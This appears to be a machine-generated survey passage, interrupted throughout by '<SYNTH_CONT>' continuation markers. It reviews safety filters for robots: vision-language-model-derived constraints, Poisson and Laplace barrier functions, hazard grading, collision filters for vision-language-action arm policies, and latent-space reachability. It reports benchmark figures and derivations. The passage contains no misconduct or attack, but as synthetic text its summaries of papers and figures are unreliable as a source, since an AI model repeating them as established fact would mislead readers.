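The researchers measured the detection rate on 100 images of their own test environments. The rate covers only the VLM's answers and does not account for errors in segmentation, depth or position. Kim and colleagues avoid the independence assumption by calibrating their predictions on 1,000 complete recorded runs, so the data already include correlations between frames of a run.

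### Sixty simulated trials and thirty real ones

Ravichandran and colleagues designed twelve simulated tasks and ran each five times. The six unsafe tasks included the line of cones, a working forklift that the robot had to stay a metre away from, and a lawn beside a pavement. In the six safe tasks, such as driving through a narrow warehouse aisle, the filter only had to let the robot pass.

The experiments compared CORE with three other versions, all with the same kind of barrier filter. The oracle version received the correct rules in words beforehand. The version without context is the system mentioned earlier, whose language model wrote the rules in advance. The geometric version avoided only solid obstacles.

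| Version | Safe tasks completed | Unsafe tasks handled correctly | Failures from wrong or missing rules | Failures from grounding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oracle | 30 of 30 | 29 of 30 | 0 | 1 |
| CORE | 29 of 30 | 28 of 30 | 2 | 1 |
| No context | 28 of 30 | 5 of 30 | 26 | 1 |
| Geometric | 30 of 30 | 0 of 30 | 30 | 0 |

CORE had to infer the rules, but it succeeded in only two fewer trials than the oracle. It succeeded in 28 trials, compared with 5 for the version without context, a difference far too large to be chance. Both had the same safety instructions, so the difference shows the value of images from the actual scene.

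The researchers treat CORE's success in 93% of the unsafe trials as support for the 90% guarantee. With 30 trials, however, the result is also compatible with a true success rate of 78%. The tasks also match the prompt closely. In the prompt, the researchers explain that objects in a line, a curve or a perimeter can block a path, and one of the tasks has a line of cones. The buildings were new to the VLM, but the researchers had these kinds of hazard in mind when they wrote the prompt. A leaking gas bottle or an unstable stack of boxes would have been a harder test.

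In laboratory trials on a real Boston Dynamics Spot, a four-legged robot, CORE succeeded 26 times out of 30, failing twice in the safe tasks and twice in the unsafe ones. In one failure, the VLM's rules were too cautious and blocked a safe path. The other three came from misplaced constraints and misdetected objects. These are grounding errors, which the probability bound does not cover. The geometric version completed all the safe tasks and none of the unsafe ones.

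CORE's prompt also leaves out the robot's task, so CORE gives the same answer for the same image whatever the robot is doing. A robot delivering medicine should keep away from a wet floor, but one sent to mop it has to drive there. Sosa Guzmán, Song and colleagues (2026) criticize CORE for this in *Grounding Object-to-Object Hazard Reasoning into 3D Risk Fields for Task-Conditioned Safety*, and they give their own VLM the task along with the image. They work with a robot arm and did not compare their system with CORE directly, but their objection follows from CORE's design and doesn't need an experiment.

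### A slower model or a less accurate one

Ravichandran and colleagues tested five open VLMs on the 100 images. One, the 13-billion-parameter version of Llava, never produced a usable answer because its output did not follow the required format. The table shows the share of unsafe regions each of the other four identified and the time it took. The last three columns apply these figures to a robot that drives 4 m towards a hazard at 0.35 m/s.

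| Model | Unsafe regions found | Time per answer | Answers in 4 m | All miss, if errors are independent | All miss, if errors repeat |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 67% | 2.2 s | 5 | 0.4% | 33% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 85% | 4.1 s | 2 | 2.3% | 15% |
| Llava 34B | 56% | 6.0 s | 1 | 44% | 44% |
| Qwen3-VL 30B | 73% | 26.6 s | 0 | no answer in time | no answer in time |

The small Gemma model is safer if errors in successive frames are independent, because it gets five chances to find the hazard, but the large one is safer if the models repeat their errors. Ravichandran and colleagues did not measure how strongly these errors are correlated. They chose the large model for its balance of speed and accuracy and left the trade-off to future work.

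When the safety instructions were removed from the prompt, the large Gemma model found 80% of the unsafe regions instead of 85%, and its score for safe regions hardly changed. Without the written justification before the predicates, it answered in 2.8 seconds instead of 4.1, but it found only 77% of the unsafe regions, and its score for safe regions fell from 91% to 61%. The justification therefore mainly prevents false alarms, which block the robot.

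A VLM can respond much faster if it doesn't have to write text. In *Semantically Adaptive Control Barrier Functions with Vision-Language Models for Real-Time Robot Navigation*, Chen and Chandra (2026) read a single signal from the probabilities the model assigns to possible next words, which takes 0.158 seconds on average. The signal adjusts how cautious a barrier filter is, and their robot kept about 40 cm more distance from a person than from a harmless object in the same place. However, a single number can't represent a rule such as the gap between two cones being closed.

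## Grading hazards instead of declaring them forbidden

A single caution number, such as the one in Chen and Chandra's filter, can represent hitting a person as worse than hitting a chair. Enlarging the forbidden region around people would make a robot leave them more room, but it may block a narrow corridor. For a robot arm, Brunke and colleagues instead changed a barrier parameter near fragile objects. A group at the California Institute of Technology has developed a more general method for whole rooms. The forbidden region covers only the obstacles themselves, and each obstacle has a grade that determines how fast the robot may approach it.

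### A barrier function from Poisson's equation

The method starts from an occupancy map, a grid that records which parts of the surroundings contain solid objects. Bahati, Bena and Ames (2025), in *Dynamic Safety in Complex Environments*, turn this map into a barrier function *h* by solving Poisson's equation:

Δh = f in the free space, where f is negative

h = 0 at the edge of every obstacle

The Laplacian Δh is the sum of the second derivatives of *h* in each coordinate direction. Where it is negative, *h* is higher at a point than on average around it, so *h* can't have a minimum inside the free space. Its minimum must be at the obstacles' edges, where *h* is zero, so *h* is positive throughout the free space. Its shape resembles a membrane fixed to the obstacles' edges and inflated from below.

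A barrier function also needs a slope at the edge of the safe region, because the filter uses it to find the way back to safety. Hopf's lemma guarantees this slope. The solution is also smooth if *f* is smooth and the obstacles have no sharp corners. The distance to the nearest obstacle is a more obvious barrier function, but it has a ridge halfway between two obstacles where the slope suddenly reverses. In simulations by Bahati and colleagues, a filter based on distance made the robot oscillate near such ridges, while one based on the Poisson function did not.

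For a robot with momentum, the method subtracts a penalty that grows as the robot's velocity gets further from a safe velocity. The proof for this case assumes that the robot can accelerate as hard as necessary, so it doesn't cover the cart, which has weak brakes.

### Stronger arrows around riskier obstacles

An ordinary barrier filter uses the slope of *h* to decide which movements to restrict. In *Risk-Aware Safety Filters with Poisson Safety Functions and Laplace Guidance Fields*, Bahati, Bena and colleagues (2025) replace the slope with a separate field of arrows **v**, called a Laplace guidance field. At an obstacle's surface, the arrows point straight away from it:

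**v** = b**n**

Here **n** is the direction into the obstacle and *b*, the boundary flux, is a negative number that the designer chooses. A flux of −2 gives arrows twice as long as a flux of −1. In the free space, each component of **v** satisfies Laplace's equation, Δv = 0, which blends the arrows from different obstacles smoothly. The filter then permits a velocity **u** only if

**v** · **u** ≥ −γh

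At the edge of an obstacle, *h* is zero, so the condition becomes **v** · **u** ≥ 0. Since **v** points straight away from the obstacle, this rules out any movement into it, whatever the length of **v**. A robot that starts in the free space therefore stays there for every choice of negative fluxes. The proof assumes that the robot follows velocity commands exactly.

### A corridor with a wall and a person

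Suppose a corridor is 4 m long, with a wall at one end and a person standing at the other, and let *x* be the distance from the wall. With f = −1, Poisson's equation is h″ = −1, with *h* equal to zero at both ends. Its solution is

h = x(4 − x)/2

Now give the wall a flux of −0.5 and the person a flux of −1.7. The arrow at the wall is +0.5, pointing into the corridor, and the arrow at the person is −1.7, pointing back towards the wall. In one dimension, Laplace's equation makes the field a straight line between these values:

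v = 0.5 − 0.55x

Half a metre from the person, *x* is 3.5, *h* is 0.875 and *v* is −1.425. With γ = 1, the filter requires −1.425u ≥ −0.875, so the robot may approach at up to 0.61 m/s. The table gives the limits at other distances, and its middle column shows the case where both ends have a flux of −1.

| Distance from the obstacle ahead | Towards the wall | Towards either end, equal fluxes | Towards the person |
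|---|---|---|---|
| 1 m | no limit | 3.0 m/s | 1.3 m/s |
| 50 cm | 3.9 m/s | 1.2 m/s | 0.61 m/s |
| 20 cm | 0.97 m/s | 0.42 m/s | 0.24 m/s |
| 10 cm | 0.44 m/s | 0.21 m/s | 0.12 m/s |
| contact | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If the nominal policy drives at 1 m/s, the filter starts to slow the robot 79 cm from the person and 20 cm from the wall. With equal fluxes, it would start at 44 cm for both. A robot that keeps trying to go forward will still slowly approach the person, because the forbidden region is the same as with equal fluxes. In an open room, the robot can turn aside, and because the filter deflects it earlier, it passes farther from the person.

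The field also changes sign at 0.91 m from the wall, well away from the middle of the corridor. If the person walks towards the robot, the filter moves the robot along the arrows, backing it towards the wall. Keeping the robot farther from one obstacle can therefore bring it closer to another.

### Levels that a person assigns

In an example from Bahati and colleagues, an image model labels obstacles as walls, chairs or people, and someone assigns these labels priorities of 1, 3 and 6, respectively. The formula w = 1 − e^(−αr) converts a priority *r* into a risk between 0 and 1, which sets the flux. The formula preserves the ranking, but the constant α determines how far apart the risks are. With α = 0.5, the chair's risk is 0.78 and the person's is 0.95, so the robot would treat them almost alike. With α = 0.1, the risks are 0.26 and 0.45.

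The same procedure can grade obstacles by their speed or by the uncertainty in their position. Bahati and colleagues tested it only in simulation. They show that the zone where the filter intervenes is much larger around the person than around the chair or wall, but they report no collision rates or distances.

### Classes from an onboard camera

*Safe-SAGE* (Yang, Bena and colleagues, 2026) brings the method to real robots, mainly a four-legged Unitree Go2. A small segmentation network, YOLOv11n, finds people in the camera image. A tracker combines these labels with laser measurements, so the robot still treats someone as a person after they leave the camera's view. The network only classifies obstacles, and the researchers set the fluxes by hand, at −1.7 for people and −0.5 for other objects. They also add a sideways component to the field so that the robot passes people on a chosen side.

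The robot's onboard computer updates both fields about 15 times a second. A person walking at 1.4 m/s moves about 10 cm between updates, and the filter allows for this by estimating how fast *h* is changing.

Yang and colleagues prove that the robot stays in the free space at any fixed heading, whatever fluxes the classes produce. The proof doesn't fully cover turning, and a long robot can hit a wall by rotating on the spot. They describe two ways to address this and report that the robot remained safe in all the hardware trials. They also note that the guarantee depends on the accuracy of the occupancy map. The arm filter that Wilkinson, Fourney and colleagues (2026) build on Poisson functions in *VLPSA* similarly depends on a conservative estimate of the obstacles' shapes.

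To measure the effect of the grades, the researchers had a person walk towards the robot in a U-shaped corridor until it was trapped between the person and three walls. With the graded field, the robot settled 32 cm further from the person than the centre of the remaining space. With equal fluxes and no sideways component, it settled almost exactly at the centre. The shift matches the one in the one-dimensional corridor. The researchers don't report the number of trials. They also removed the graded fluxes and the sideways component at the same time, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the flux.

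### A continuous score

A person carrying a pot of boiling water is more dangerous to bump into than the same person with empty hands, but both belong to the class "person". Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *CRA*, therefore replace the classes in Safe-SAGE with a risk score. Their system estimates four factors from camera and laser data:

- kinetic risk, from the object's estimated mass and its speed relative to the robot
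- potential risk, from mass and height
- contact risk, from sharp edges and points
- thermal risk, from visible steam, smoke or flames

The system multiplies the severity of each factor by a score for how likely the robot is to encounter it on its route. It then combines the four results r₁ to r₄ into a score φ, which sets the flux:

φ = 1 − (1 − r₁)(1 − r₂)(1 − r₃)(1 − r₄)

b = −(0.5 + 1.2φ)

The flux therefore runs from −0.5 to −1.7, the two values that Yang and colleagues chose by hand. It is negative for every score, as the collision proof requires. A factor with no usable evidence counts as 0.25. If all four factors are unknown, φ is 0.68 and the flux is −1.32, so the robot treats the object more like a person than a wall. Laser measurements that match nothing in the image stay in the map as obstacles.

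CRA's scores are flexible, but they come from formulas that Zheng and colleagues wrote to turn image networks' measurements into risk. CRA doesn't use a language model to judge what is dangerous.

In a test on photographs, 50 sharp objects averaged a score of 0.709 and 50 blunt ones 0.576. The corresponding fluxes, −1.35 and −1.19, differ modestly. When a simulated robot passed a stationary object at 0.2 and then at 0.8 m/s, the score rose only from 0.449 to 0.463, although the kinetic energy was 16 times as high. The robot made a larger detour at the higher speed, but the flux changed by less than 2%, so the detour was probably due more to the filter, which intervenes earlier when the commanded speed is higher.

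In another simulation, the robot stayed farther from a person carrying a steaming pot than a robot using Safe-SAGE did, because Safe-SAGE recognized only the person. The researchers detected the simulated steam by comparing each image with one of the same scene without steam, which a robot in a real restaurant would not have. They plan to test on real robots.

### How well do models' grades match people's?

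Chen, Dominguez-Kuhne and colleagues (2025), in *Semantic-Metric Bayesian Risk Fields*, do use a language model to grade hazards. ChatGPT 5 rated about 60,000 pairs of household objects from 1 (unsafe) to 5 (safe). These ratings supply a prior, the probability that a pair is safe before anyone considers how far apart the objects are. The researchers then recorded seven videos of a person carrying objects past other objects, and trained a small network to predict how much distance people keep. They multiply the two:

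viability(d) = P(distance < d | safe, pair) × P(safe | pair)

Higher viability means lower risk. Suppose a person carrying a knife came within 20 cm of an object in 10% of the video frames, and the prior for the pair is 0.5. The viability at 20 cm is then 0.05. The robot's planner requires at least 0.1, so the robot must stay further away. Unlike a boundary flux, this grade forbids more space, and there is no proof that the method keeps the robot out of that space.

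Chen and colleagues tested whether the risk estimates agree with human judgment. They showed 17 people five videos from each of two scenes, in which a cup moved towards various objects, and the participants ranked the videos by risk. ChatGPT 5 and Gemini 3 picked the most and least risky movement from only the first and last frame of each video. The table shows how often their picks matched the participants' choice, with both models combined.

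| Question | With extended reasoning | Instant answers |
|---|---|---|
| Kitchen, least risky | 6 of 6 | 1 of 6 |
| Kitchen, most risky | 6 of 6 | 3 of 6 |
| Shelf, least risky | 2 of 6 | 5 of 8 |
| Shelf, most risky | 1 of 6 | 1 of 8 |

Random guessing would be right one time in five. The models picked the riskiest shelf, which held a laptop, in only two of 14 attempts, even though water near a laptop is a standard example of a semantic hazard. It may have been hard to determine from two frames where the cup was going. According to the paper's table, the combined risk model, which saw 20 frames per video, matched the participants on all four questions. However, its published scores rank the stationery shelf as the safest, while the table lists the notepad shelf as the correct answer for the other models. By that standard, the risk model was right on three of four.

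In a separate test, 14 people rated robot arm movements in 16 situations. Movements planned with the risk model received the best rating 134 times out of 224, compared with 62 for movements steered by a person and at most 14 for either of two learned policies. These ratings support combining a language model's prior with human videos, but not using a model's ratings alone.

The VLM that Chen and Chandra use also separates hazards only weakly. On a scale from 0 to 1, it gave a cardboard box a caution score of 0.36, a person 0.51 and a hospital bed 0.55. They compared it with the larger GPT-5.6 on five pairs of images, with a person in one image and an object in the other. The average gap between the person's score and the object's was 0.80 for GPT-5.6 and 0.14 for the smaller model. Better models may therefore give more useful grades, although GPT-5.6 was too slow for their robot.

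### What a wrong grade can and cannot do

The case for grading is that it limits the damage from these mistakes. If the image network in Safe-SAGE misses the person in the corridor, the laser still detects an obstacle there, and the filter still prevents the robot from driving into it. But the filter assigns the person the flux of a wall, so the robot starts to slow down at 23 cm instead of 79 cm. By contrast, if Brunke and colleagues' language model misses a semantic hazard, no constraint covers it.

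But the lost distance can matter when the obstacle moves. In one of Chen and Chandra's simulations, where a person walked across the robot's path, only the filter with the caution score avoided a collision at speeds between 0.7 and 0.85 m/s. The collision proofs for moving obstacles depend on knowing how the free space is changing. Yang and colleagues estimate this from recent measurements and assume that obstacles keep their velocity. That assumption fails when someone standing still suddenly steps forward, and extra distance then gives the robot time to react.

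A more basic objection is that a flux can only be assigned on a surface. A spill is flat, so it doesn't appear in the occupancy map and has no edge to grade. Zheng and colleagues showed this problem with a shallow hole in a simulated floor. The Safe-SAGE robot drove into it. The CRA robot went around, but only after the researchers had tilted its laser scanner 17° downwards so that it could measure the hole, which the program then marked as a region of risk. A puddle has no measurable depth, so an image model would have to find and outline it. Grading would then depend on the same grounding step as the systems that declare regions forbidden, and would also miss any puddle the image model overlooked.

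Once the puddle is on the map as an obstacle, its grade affects only how the robot approaches the edge. No flux value lets the robot cross the puddle slowly, whereas Feng and colleagues' speed limit inside a region would.

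## Barrier filters for vision-language-action policies

A vision-language-action (VLA) policy is a neural network that maps camera images and an instruction directly to robot movements. It learns from demonstrations and has no explicit map of obstacles, so it may knock over a glass on its way to a plate. Retraining a policy to be safer is expensive. Since late 2025, several groups have instead left the policy unchanged and placed a barrier filter between it and the robot arm. In most cases the policy is π0.5, from the company Physical Intelligence.

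### One obstacle, named at the start

*VLSA* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes an early filter of this kind, AEGIS. Before the arm moves, the vision-language model GLM-4.5V receives the instruction and a camera image and is prompted to name the single most critical obstacle, for example "red milk carton". A detector, GroundingDINO, draws a rectangle around the carton, and a program uses depth images from two sides to turn the rectangle's contents into a point cloud. The program discards the 20% of points farthest from the centre, keeps the largest remaining cluster, and fits the smallest ellipsoid that encloses it.

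The smallest ellipsoid around a box is about 1.73 times as long as the box in each direction. A carton 10 cm wide and 20 cm tall would get an ellipsoid 17 cm wide and 35 cm tall, which reaches 7 cm above the carton. Discarding points shrinks the ellipsoid and can leave a corner of the carton unprotected.

A second ellipsoid encloses the robot's hand. To measure the gap, the filter places a plane against the hand's ellipsoid and calculates the distance *h* from the plane to the obstacle's ellipsoid. If *h* is positive, the plane separates the two shapes. A badly placed plane would understate the gap, so the filter also rotates the plane to increase *h*. Twenty times a second, it solves the usual quadratic program, here with the barrier condition

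dh/dt ≥ −10 h

The hand may therefore approach at up to 50 cm/s when the gap is 5 cm and at up to 10 cm/s when it is 1 cm. The calculation takes 0.356 ms, less than 2% of the control cycle.

Hu and colleagues tested AEGIS on SafeLIBERO, which adds obstacles to 16 tasks from LIBERO, a simulated benchmark for robot arms. Each task has one version with an obstacle near the target and another with an obstacle in the arm's path. Each version has 50 episodes, for a total of 1,600.

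| Movements allowed | Filter | Episodes without collision | Task success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translation only | none | 18.7% | 50.9% |
| Translation only | AEGIS | 77.9% | 68.1% |
| Translation and rotation | none | 17.1% | 57.8% |
| Translation and rotation | AEGIS | 68.9% | 67.5% |

Task success rose along with safety because the unfiltered policy often knocked over obstacles, which then hid the object it had to pick up. Success fell only on the suite of long tasks with rotation, from 54.3% to 46.3%. Hu and colleagues observed that the filter can push the arm into unfamiliar positions, as Römer and colleagues did with diffusion policies. In this case, the positions were unusually high.

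*Neuro-Symbolic Safety Guidance for Vision-Language-Action Models via Constrained Flow Matching* (English, Zheng and Ewetz, 2026) applies the constraints while the policy is generating an action instead of correcting the finished action. On eight SafeLIBERO scenarios, the method avoided collisions in 84% of episodes, compared with 75% for AEGIS, but the average episode took about 306 steps instead of 201.

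Hu and colleagues prove that the hand can't touch the obstacle if the VLM names the right object and the ellipsoids fully enclose both the obstacle and the hand. They attribute the remaining collisions to misidentified or misplaced obstacles, discarded points, and parts of the arm that the filter does not cover.

Later tests suggest that wrong names are a minor cause of collisions. When Wilkinson and colleagues gave AEGIS the correct names, 73.0% of episodes had no collision, so more than a quarter still did. *Multi-Link Safety Filtering for VLA Policies Around Moving Hazards* (Agarwal and Raghunathan, 2026) used a different model, Qwen3-VL, and measured about 69% without a collision. The four-point gap is a rough estimate because Wilkinson and colleagues also counted collisions differently.

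In AEGIS, the VLM only identifies the object most in the way. The filter then applies ordinary collision avoidance, treating a vase and a cereal box alike. If the VLM names a laptop, the arm may still carry a cup of water through the space above the laptop's ellipsoid. Sosa Guzmán and colleagues tested this kind of hazard with a different controller, using a simulated arm that had to move a coffee cup next to a laptop. With ordinary obstacle avoidance, the arm succeeded without passing over the laptop in 10% of runs. This rose to 60% when a VLM also marked the space above the laptop as hazardous.

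### Reading the target from the policy's attention

AEGIS calls its VLM only once because the call takes too long to repeat while the arm moves. If someone then moves the carton, the ellipsoid stays where it was. *Your Model Already Knows* (Park, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents KNOWS, a filter that avoids the VLM call. KNOWS uses the policy itself to identify the object the policy is reaching for, and treats every other object as an obstacle. Unlike filters trained on a policy's internal features, it needs no training.

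A policy such as π0.5 divides each image into small patches. Units called attention heads then calculate how much weight each patch should have in the choice of actions. Park and colleagues recorded all the heads during four episodes and found a few that gave high weights to the object the arm was approaching. They chose the strongest, head 3 in layer 12, and used it for all the tests. While the arm moves, the program takes five steps:

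1. It recalculates the weights that this head assigns to the image patches.
2. It projects each object's ellipsoid onto the image and adds up the weights of the patches the object covers.
3. It sums these weights over several recent frames and divides them by the object's area in the image.
4. If the highest result exceeds the second highest by a set margin, that object is the target. Otherwise, there is no target.
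5. The filter applies a barrier constraint to every object except the target. If no action satisfies all the constraints, the arm stops.

Dividing by area keeps large objects from ranking first merely because they cover more patches. For example, a bowl that covers 400 pixels and receives a weight of 0.2 ranks above a box that covers 2,000 pixels and receives 0.5.

Reading the attention takes 0.8 ms, whereas the VLM in Agarwal and Raghunathan's system took 1.15 seconds on a laptop to name a hazard. But KNOWS also has to track the objects and solve the optimization problem, so the whole filter takes 49 ms of the 50 ms available per step. The policy takes another 30 ms on average, so the two can keep up only if they run in parallel, and Park and colleagues used two graphics cards.

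They added moving obstacles to SafeLIBERO and compared KNOWS with a filter that models a single obstacle, fixed at its starting position. The table averages their results over the four task suites. Safe success means the arm finished the task without a collision.

| Obstacle | Measure | No filter | Fixed obstacle | KNOWS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Still, near the target | Collisions | 88% | 18% | 24% |
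| Still, near the target | Safe success | 12% | 63% | 60% |
| Still, in the path | Collisions | 77% | 24% | 31% |
| Still, in the path | Safe success | 20% | 56% | 54% |
| Moving | Collisions | 76% | 71% | 27% |
| Moving | Safe success | 21% | 26% | 56% |

With moving obstacles, the fixed ellipsoid filter was hardly better than no filter. With still obstacles, the robot collided somewhat more often under KNOWS than under the fixed ellipsoid, but the ellipsoid filter had an advantage because it took the obstacle's identity and position from the simulator, whereas a real VLM would sometimes choose the wrong object.

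Attention can also fall on the wrong object, and the filter then removes the constraint from an object that the arm should avoid. This is more dangerous than when no object gets clearly more attention than the others. In that case, the filter treats every object as an obstacle, including the target, so the arm stays clear of them all but can't pick anything up.

These mistakes are also likely to happen when the policy makes its own. If the policy reaches for a vase instead of a jug, its attention is probably on the vase, so the filter stops protecting the vase just as the hand approaches it. *LIBERO-Safety* (Cui, Zhang et al., 2026) found that policies often grasp the wrong object when several look alike.

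Park and colleagues' data also suggest that the signal is weaker in episodes where the policy goes on to fail. In 80 episodes of long tasks, they measured the attention on the correct target early in each episode. A randomly chosen successful episode had a higher value than a randomly chosen failure 89% of the time. Low attention could serve as a warning that the task is likely to fail. The weaker signal may also help explain why KNOWS did poorly on long tasks with a still obstacle in the path, where it collided in 39.5% of episodes, compared with 14.0% for the fixed-obstacle filter.

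KNOWS makes no judgment about harm. The policy's attention determines which object the arm may touch, and everything else is collision avoidance.

### The held object and the rest of the arm

AEGIS and KNOWS protect only the hand. The forearm or the bottom of a bottle hanging from the gripper can hit a glass while the hand stays clear. Wilkinson and colleagues designed VLPSA to prevent both. It builds an occupancy map of everything its sensors detect and solves Poisson's equation to get a barrier function, as described in the previous section.

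The program spreads sample points over the arm's surface and applies the barrier condition at each one. It also enlarges the obstacles by the spacing between the points, so that nothing can slip through the gaps. When the gripper closes on an object, the program adds points around the object and treats it as part of the arm.

Finding a way through clutter requires a fine map, but solving the equation on a 1 cm grid across the whole workspace makes each update take 262 ms. VLPSA therefore uses a 3 cm grid for the workspace and a 1 cm grid for the area around the task, which together take 8.5 ms. At each point, it uses the larger of the two barrier values, which corrects an error in each grid. The coarse grid may close a gap that is open on the fine grid, and the fine grid's values fall to zero at its edges even where the space is free.

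Wilkinson and colleagues ran 1,600 SafeLIBERO episodes with each of these versions:

| Filter | Episodes without collision | Task success | Safe success |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 23.1% | 49.1% | 18.3% |
| AEGIS | 73.0% | 68.1% | 54.4% |
| VLPSA without the held object | 76.7% | 52.2% | 38.0% |
| VLPSA | 91.2% | 55.5% | 52.1% |

Most of the improvement over AEGIS came from protecting the held object. Without that protection, VLPSA avoided collisions in only about four percentage points more episodes than AEGIS, even though it covered the whole arm. The researchers note that most potential collisions in this benchmark involve the end of the arm, so it is a weak test of forearm protection.

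VLPSA had a third as many collisions as AEGIS but about the same safe success rate, because the arm failed to finish the task more often. In the suite with varied target objects, VLPSA's task success rate was 39.0%, compared with 68.2% for AEGIS. In some failures, the policy tried to pick up an object that the filter blocked it from touching. On long tasks, however, VLPSA's safe success rate was 50.2%, almost twice AEGIS's 26.0%.

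The proof for held objects assumes that the object starts clear of obstacles and does not slip in the gripper. An object on a table starts in contact with the table, so at first the filter can only steer it towards the safe set. In *WBAG*, Zhen, Jo and colleagues (2026) built another filter for the whole arm and the held object, and they state that their guarantee doesn't cover the moment of grasping either. Their filter kept the scene free of collisions in 97.38% of SafeLIBERO episodes and achieved 59.38% safe success. They monitored more objects for collisions than VLPSA did, so the two papers' figures are not directly comparable.

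Wilkinson and colleagues also ran VLPSA on a real robot arm trained to put a banana in a bowl. The arm completed the task twice in a continuous trial while a person and a ball repeatedly got in its way. The program identified the banana and the bowl from the task description and removed them from the occupancy map so that the arm could touch them. It treated everything else as an obstacle, whether a ball or a person's hand, and no language model judged what was dangerous.

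### Following a hazard as it moves

Agarwal and Raghunathan extended AEGIS, which left the forearm unprotected and treated the obstacle as fixed. Their filter covers the gripper, wrist and forearm with five ellipsoids, each with its own barrier constraint, but leaves the elbow and upper arm unprotected. A VLM names the hazard once, and the program then follows it with optical flow, a method that tracks small patches of an image from frame to frame. Each update takes about 3 ms and moves the hazard's ellipsoid without changing its shape or height, so the ellipsoid no longer matches a hazard that tips over or is lifted.

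They tested the filter under six conditions, five of which had a hazard moving at 5 cm/s. The table gives the averages.

| Filter | Collisions | Task success | Safe success |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 65.6% | 62.9% | 29.4% |
| AEGIS | 35.7% | 62.6% | 44.9% |
| Five ellipsoids and tracking | 27.3% | 61.4% | 50.4% |

The reduction in collisions compared with AEGIS was statistically significant, but the increase in safe success was not. In a separate test with stationary hazards, protecting the forearm and wrist as well as the hand lowered collisions from 31.3% to 25.2%. This comparison is better evidence for forearm protection than the one with VLPSA, because it changed only the coverage. However, with the added protection, the arm avoided the hazard but failed to finish the task in 21.9% of episodes, compared with 1.5% without a filter.

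When the hazard moved 30 cm from its starting point, a version without tracking collided in 30.3% of episodes and the full system in 22.4%. Even when given the hazard's exact shape and movement, the system still collided in 18.4%, so better perception alone would not remove most of the collisions. Possible causes are the unprotected upper arm and the filter's approximate model of how the links move. The filter also has no term for the hazard's speed. If it finds no action that satisfies all the constraints, it carries out the policy's original action, whereas KNOWS stops the arm.

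The VLM affected the results very little. Replacing its name for the hazard with a corrected description left the collision rate at 22.4%. In six of 624 episodes, however, the VLM gave the same plausible but wrong name, and the filter protected a different object. This error barely affects the average because it is rare in the benchmark, but it could happen every time in a home with that object.

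Agarwal and Raghunathan also tested the filter on a small physical arm across four tasks. The arm touched the hazard in 3 of 16 episodes with the filter and 11 of 16 without it. It completed the task in 11 episodes with the filter and 13 without it.

### Physical and semantic safety

Cui and colleagues classify SafeLIBERO as a test of physical safety only. Their benchmark, LIBERO-Safety, also tests semantic safety, meaning whether a model recognizes when it should refuse an instruction. It has four physical suites and one semantic suite, each with three difficulty levels.

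For the physical suites, Cui and colleagues fine-tuned eight VLA policies on 19,664 collision-free demonstrations. Any safety violation ended the episode and counted as a failure. For the semantic suite, they tested only RoboBrain2.0 and RynnBrain-CoP, two models that reason about scenes in text. They showed each model an image and an instruction and asked whether the action was safe. The VLA policies therefore have no semantic score. The table shows the results for π0.5, the best policy overall, and the two text models.

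| Test | Model | Level 0 | Level 1 | Level 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grasping objects safely | π0.5 | 78.7% | 59.3% | 35.3% |
| Working with a person | π0.5 | 84.7% | 88.7% | 83.3% |
| Avoiding objects on a table | π0.5 | 58.0% | 62.7% | 56.7% |
| Avoiding a hand that holds an object | π0.5 | 55.3% | 58.7% | 51.3% |
| Refusing unsafe instructions | RoboBrain2.0 | 80% | 40% | 20% |
| Refusing unsafe instructions | RynnBrain-CoP | 56% | 72% | 36% |

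In the semantic suite, level 0 contains openly harmful instructions, level 1 contains requests that violate physical common sense, and level 2 contains hazards that depend on context. Even the better model accepted 64% of the unsafe instructions at level 2.

In the physical suites, the trained policies often failed without hitting anything, because they hesitated, got stuck or picked up the wrong object. Without the extra training, π0.5 collided in 75.7% of episodes. *CarryOn* (2026) tested a barrier filter, an adapted version of AEGIS, on the benchmark's two avoidance suites with a policy called VLAct. With the filter, violations fell from 69.3% to 44.8% of episodes, and success without violations rose from 4.3% to 13.0%.

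None of these collision filters can reject an instruction. They also have to let the arm touch the objects the task requires, which may be the source of the harm. If someone tells a robot to put a metal cup in a microwave, a collision filter can keep the robot from bumping into anything on the way, but it won't stop the robot from putting the cup inside.

Sosa Guzmán and colleagues therefore added a separate check before the arm moves. They gave GPT-4o the image, the task and a fixed set of possible responses. It rejected all 96 attempts at three harmful tasks, including the one with the metal cup, and none of the 183 attempts at tasks that the robot could do safely. These results are encouraging but limited, because the tests covered only a few scenes.

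*HazardArena* (2026) tests VLA policies on pairs of similar safe and unsafe situations. Training on safe tasks made the policies more capable but did not ensure that they avoided the unsafe versions. A VLM that checked actions before the robot carried them out missed some hazards. Refusal training also had limits, because the policies learned superficial patterns when the safe and unsafe versions looked or sounded alike.

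## One learned filter that reads the constraint as text

The barrier filters in the previous section need an obstacle with a shape and a position, but some harms have neither. If a robot lifts an open bag of sweets by its closed end, the sweets fall out. An engineer would struggle to write down which positions of the hand, the bag and the sweets lead to a spill, yet a person can recognize the spill in a photograph at once. *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis* (Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy, 2025) therefore applies Hamilton-Jacobi reachability to camera images. Later systems let the user change what such a filter avoids, at first with a picture and eventually with a sentence.

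### Why a grid fails and what replaces it

A neural network called a world model compresses each camera image into a shorter list of numbers, the latent state, and predicts how an action will change that list. In one of Nakamura and colleagues' experiments, the latent state had 544 numbers. A grid with only two points per number would have more than 10¹⁶³ points, so no computer can compute the value function at every point.

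Three smaller networks replace the grid. A failure classifier ℓ(z) supplies the margin for a latent state *z*, after training on images that people have labelled as safe or failed. A safety critic Q(z, a) estimates the worst margin the robot will meet if it takes action *a* now and acts as safely as possible afterwards. An actor proposes the action with the highest score, because a program can't try out the infinitely many movements of a robot's hand. The critic learns by adjusting its estimates towards this target:

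target = (1 − γ) ℓ(z) + γ min{ ℓ(z), max over a′ of Q(z′, a′) }

Here z′ is the next latent state and γ is a discount slightly below 1. Setting γ = 1 gives the Bellman equation from the first section. With the discount, repeated updates of an exact table converge to the same answer from any starting point. Neural networks only approximate the table, so this result does not apply to them.

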